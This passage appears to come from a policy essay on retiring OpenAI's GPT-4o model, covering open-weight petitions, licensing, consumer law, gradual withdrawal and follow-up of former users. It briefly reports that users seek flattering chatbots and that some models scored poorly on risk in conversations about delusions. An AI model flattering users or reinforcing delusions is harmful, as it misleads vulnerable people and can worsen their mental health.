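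Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, points out that Elon Musk's company xAI has released the weights of two of its Grok models. This shows that a company can release a large model, but not that releasing GPT-4o would be safe. A better argument for release is that people looking for a flattering chatbot already have other choices. In tests by Nicholls and colleagues, newer models from xAI and Google scored worse than GPT-4o on risk in conversations about delusions, so releasing GPT-4o might add only modest harm. But those companies can still fix their models, whereas the original weights of GPT-4o would remain available indefinitely. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes this permanence more positively, saying that open-weight models never really retire.

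Most attached users could not run the model at home. Even if GPT-4o has only 200 billion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, it would need about 100 gigabytes of memory, several times what an ordinary computer has. Users would mostly depend on small companies that offer the model online. Some of these companies might monitor conversations carefully, while others might advertise that they have no safeguards.

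OpenAI could license the weights to one such company instead of publishing them. The contract could require age checks, crisis support and regular reports of harm, and let OpenAI end the license if the results were bad. Campaigners would lose some of the permanence they want, but this would preserve the model for ordinary users better than an archive they could not run. Licensing seems a better choice than public release while the evidence about GPT-4o's harm is so uncertain.

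### Discontinuation as dispossession

*Deprecation as dispossession*, a 2026 preprint by Luo and Chen Ying Claude, treats retiring a model as taking something away from its users, which goes further than asking for better terms. According to Wu, it argues that retiring a model can disrupt established relationships and ways of working, and that existing law and ethics do not deal adequately with these losses.

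The word "dispossession" draws attention to what users contributed. They may have spent hundreds of hours developing prompts, characters and routines that work properly only with one model. Removing the model can destroy most of that work's value, even if the company leaves the files intact. But people can be dispossessed only of something they had a claim to, and a ChatGPT subscription buys monthly access to a changing service.

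The idea fits *fine-tuned* models better. These are versions that customers pay to train further on their own examples. OpenAI closes them along with the underlying model, and from 6 January 2027 it will no longer let existing customers train new ones. Customers can keep their data but cannot take the trained model elsewhere. A right to move the model, or to receive a partial refund, seems easier to defend here because the company is ending access to something the customer helped to make.

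Consumer law covers parts of this loss. Under the European Union's 2019 directive on digital content, a company that makes a service significantly worse for a consumer generally has to give reasonable notice and allow the consumer to cancel without charge. Consumers who cancel can usually retrieve material they created. These rules support giving notice and letting people export their material, but a company can follow them without keeping the old version. The right to cancel does little for someone on a monthly plan who wants the model back.

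American law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a broken promise could matter, but "plenty of notice" is vague enough to make a claim difficult. *Open Source GPT-4o* describes the model as assistive technology under the Americans with Disabilities Act and encourages users to complain to the Justice Department. The Act can require businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled customers, but its regulations do not generally require them to stock special goods. A disabled user would probably have a stronger case for asking OpenAI to make the current ChatGPT accessible than for demanding GPT-4o.

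No general rule compensates people for the grief of losing a digital companion. Lawmakers could create one, but a narrower law requiring a minimum notice period, a usable export, and a refund of anything the customer had prepaid would be easier to apply. A court can check whether a company gave 90 days' notice much more easily than it can decide how much money someone should receive for losing a friendship with a chatbot.

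### Whether gradual withdrawal helps

There is little evidence that withdrawing a model gradually works, though it seems kinder. Wu notes that research has yet to establish how well different retirement arrangements address users' problems. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes companions with a visible life cycle, so that users expect an ending from the start, but its designs are illustrations for developers to discuss. Do and colleagues found worse reactions when companies gave no practical help. This finding is a reason to provide exports and guidance, but it provides little evidence about whether access should end all at once.

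Medicine offers precedents for both gradual and abrupt withdrawal. Doctors reduce some sedatives slowly because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. But in a British trial of 697 smokers, 49% of those who stopped all at once were abstinent four weeks later, compared with 39% of those who cut down first. Losing access to a chatbot differs from both cases, and the trial measured whether people stayed away from something harmful, not whether they felt better.

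If cutting down helps, two weeks' notice is probably too short. In the simple habit model described earlier, with a habit that fades by 10% a week, someone who halved their use on the day of the announcement would still have about 90% of the habit after two weeks and 64% after twelve. Most people would not halve their use without being asked, and some would use the AI model more because they knew it was being retired.

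A company could test this by setting one final date for everyone and randomly dividing volunteers into two groups. One group would keep normal access until the end, while the other would have a daily limit that fell over the last eight weeks. The company would then compare the groups' distress and ability to manage their work over the following months. Limits could easily backfire by making people want the model more. For now, the evidence supports giving people time and letting them choose how to use it, without forcing them to cut down.

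### Following former users

The company should recruit people for a follow-up study during the notice period, while they still have the app and a reason to answer. It should ask permission to contact them outside ChatGPT after one, three and six months, so it can also reach those who cancel.

The company should match its questions to what each person lost. It should ask people who relied on the model for help with pain or loneliness whether anything has replaced that help, and people who used it for work whether they can do the same tasks. It should ask people who are grieving whether the grief is fading and whether they are still trying to recreate the old companion. It also needs to know whether people have needed emergency care and which chatbots they now use.

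Data from ChatGPT could give an earlier warning. At the service's average rate, about 450 of 300,000 users would show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning in a given week. That number would usually vary by chance between about 410 and 490, so a rise to 550 after a retirement would deserve immediate attention. A fall might not mean that users were doing better, since the most distressed people might have left. The company should compare the rate with that of similar heavy users who had not lost a model, in case the season or a news event had affected everyone.

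The company should also decide in advance what it will do if the results are bad. It could offer affected users regular contact with a clinician, improve the successor, or temporarily restore the old model for people who seemed to be in danger without it. The last option requires the old model's weights and some ability to run them, so the company should keep both at least until the six-month results are in.
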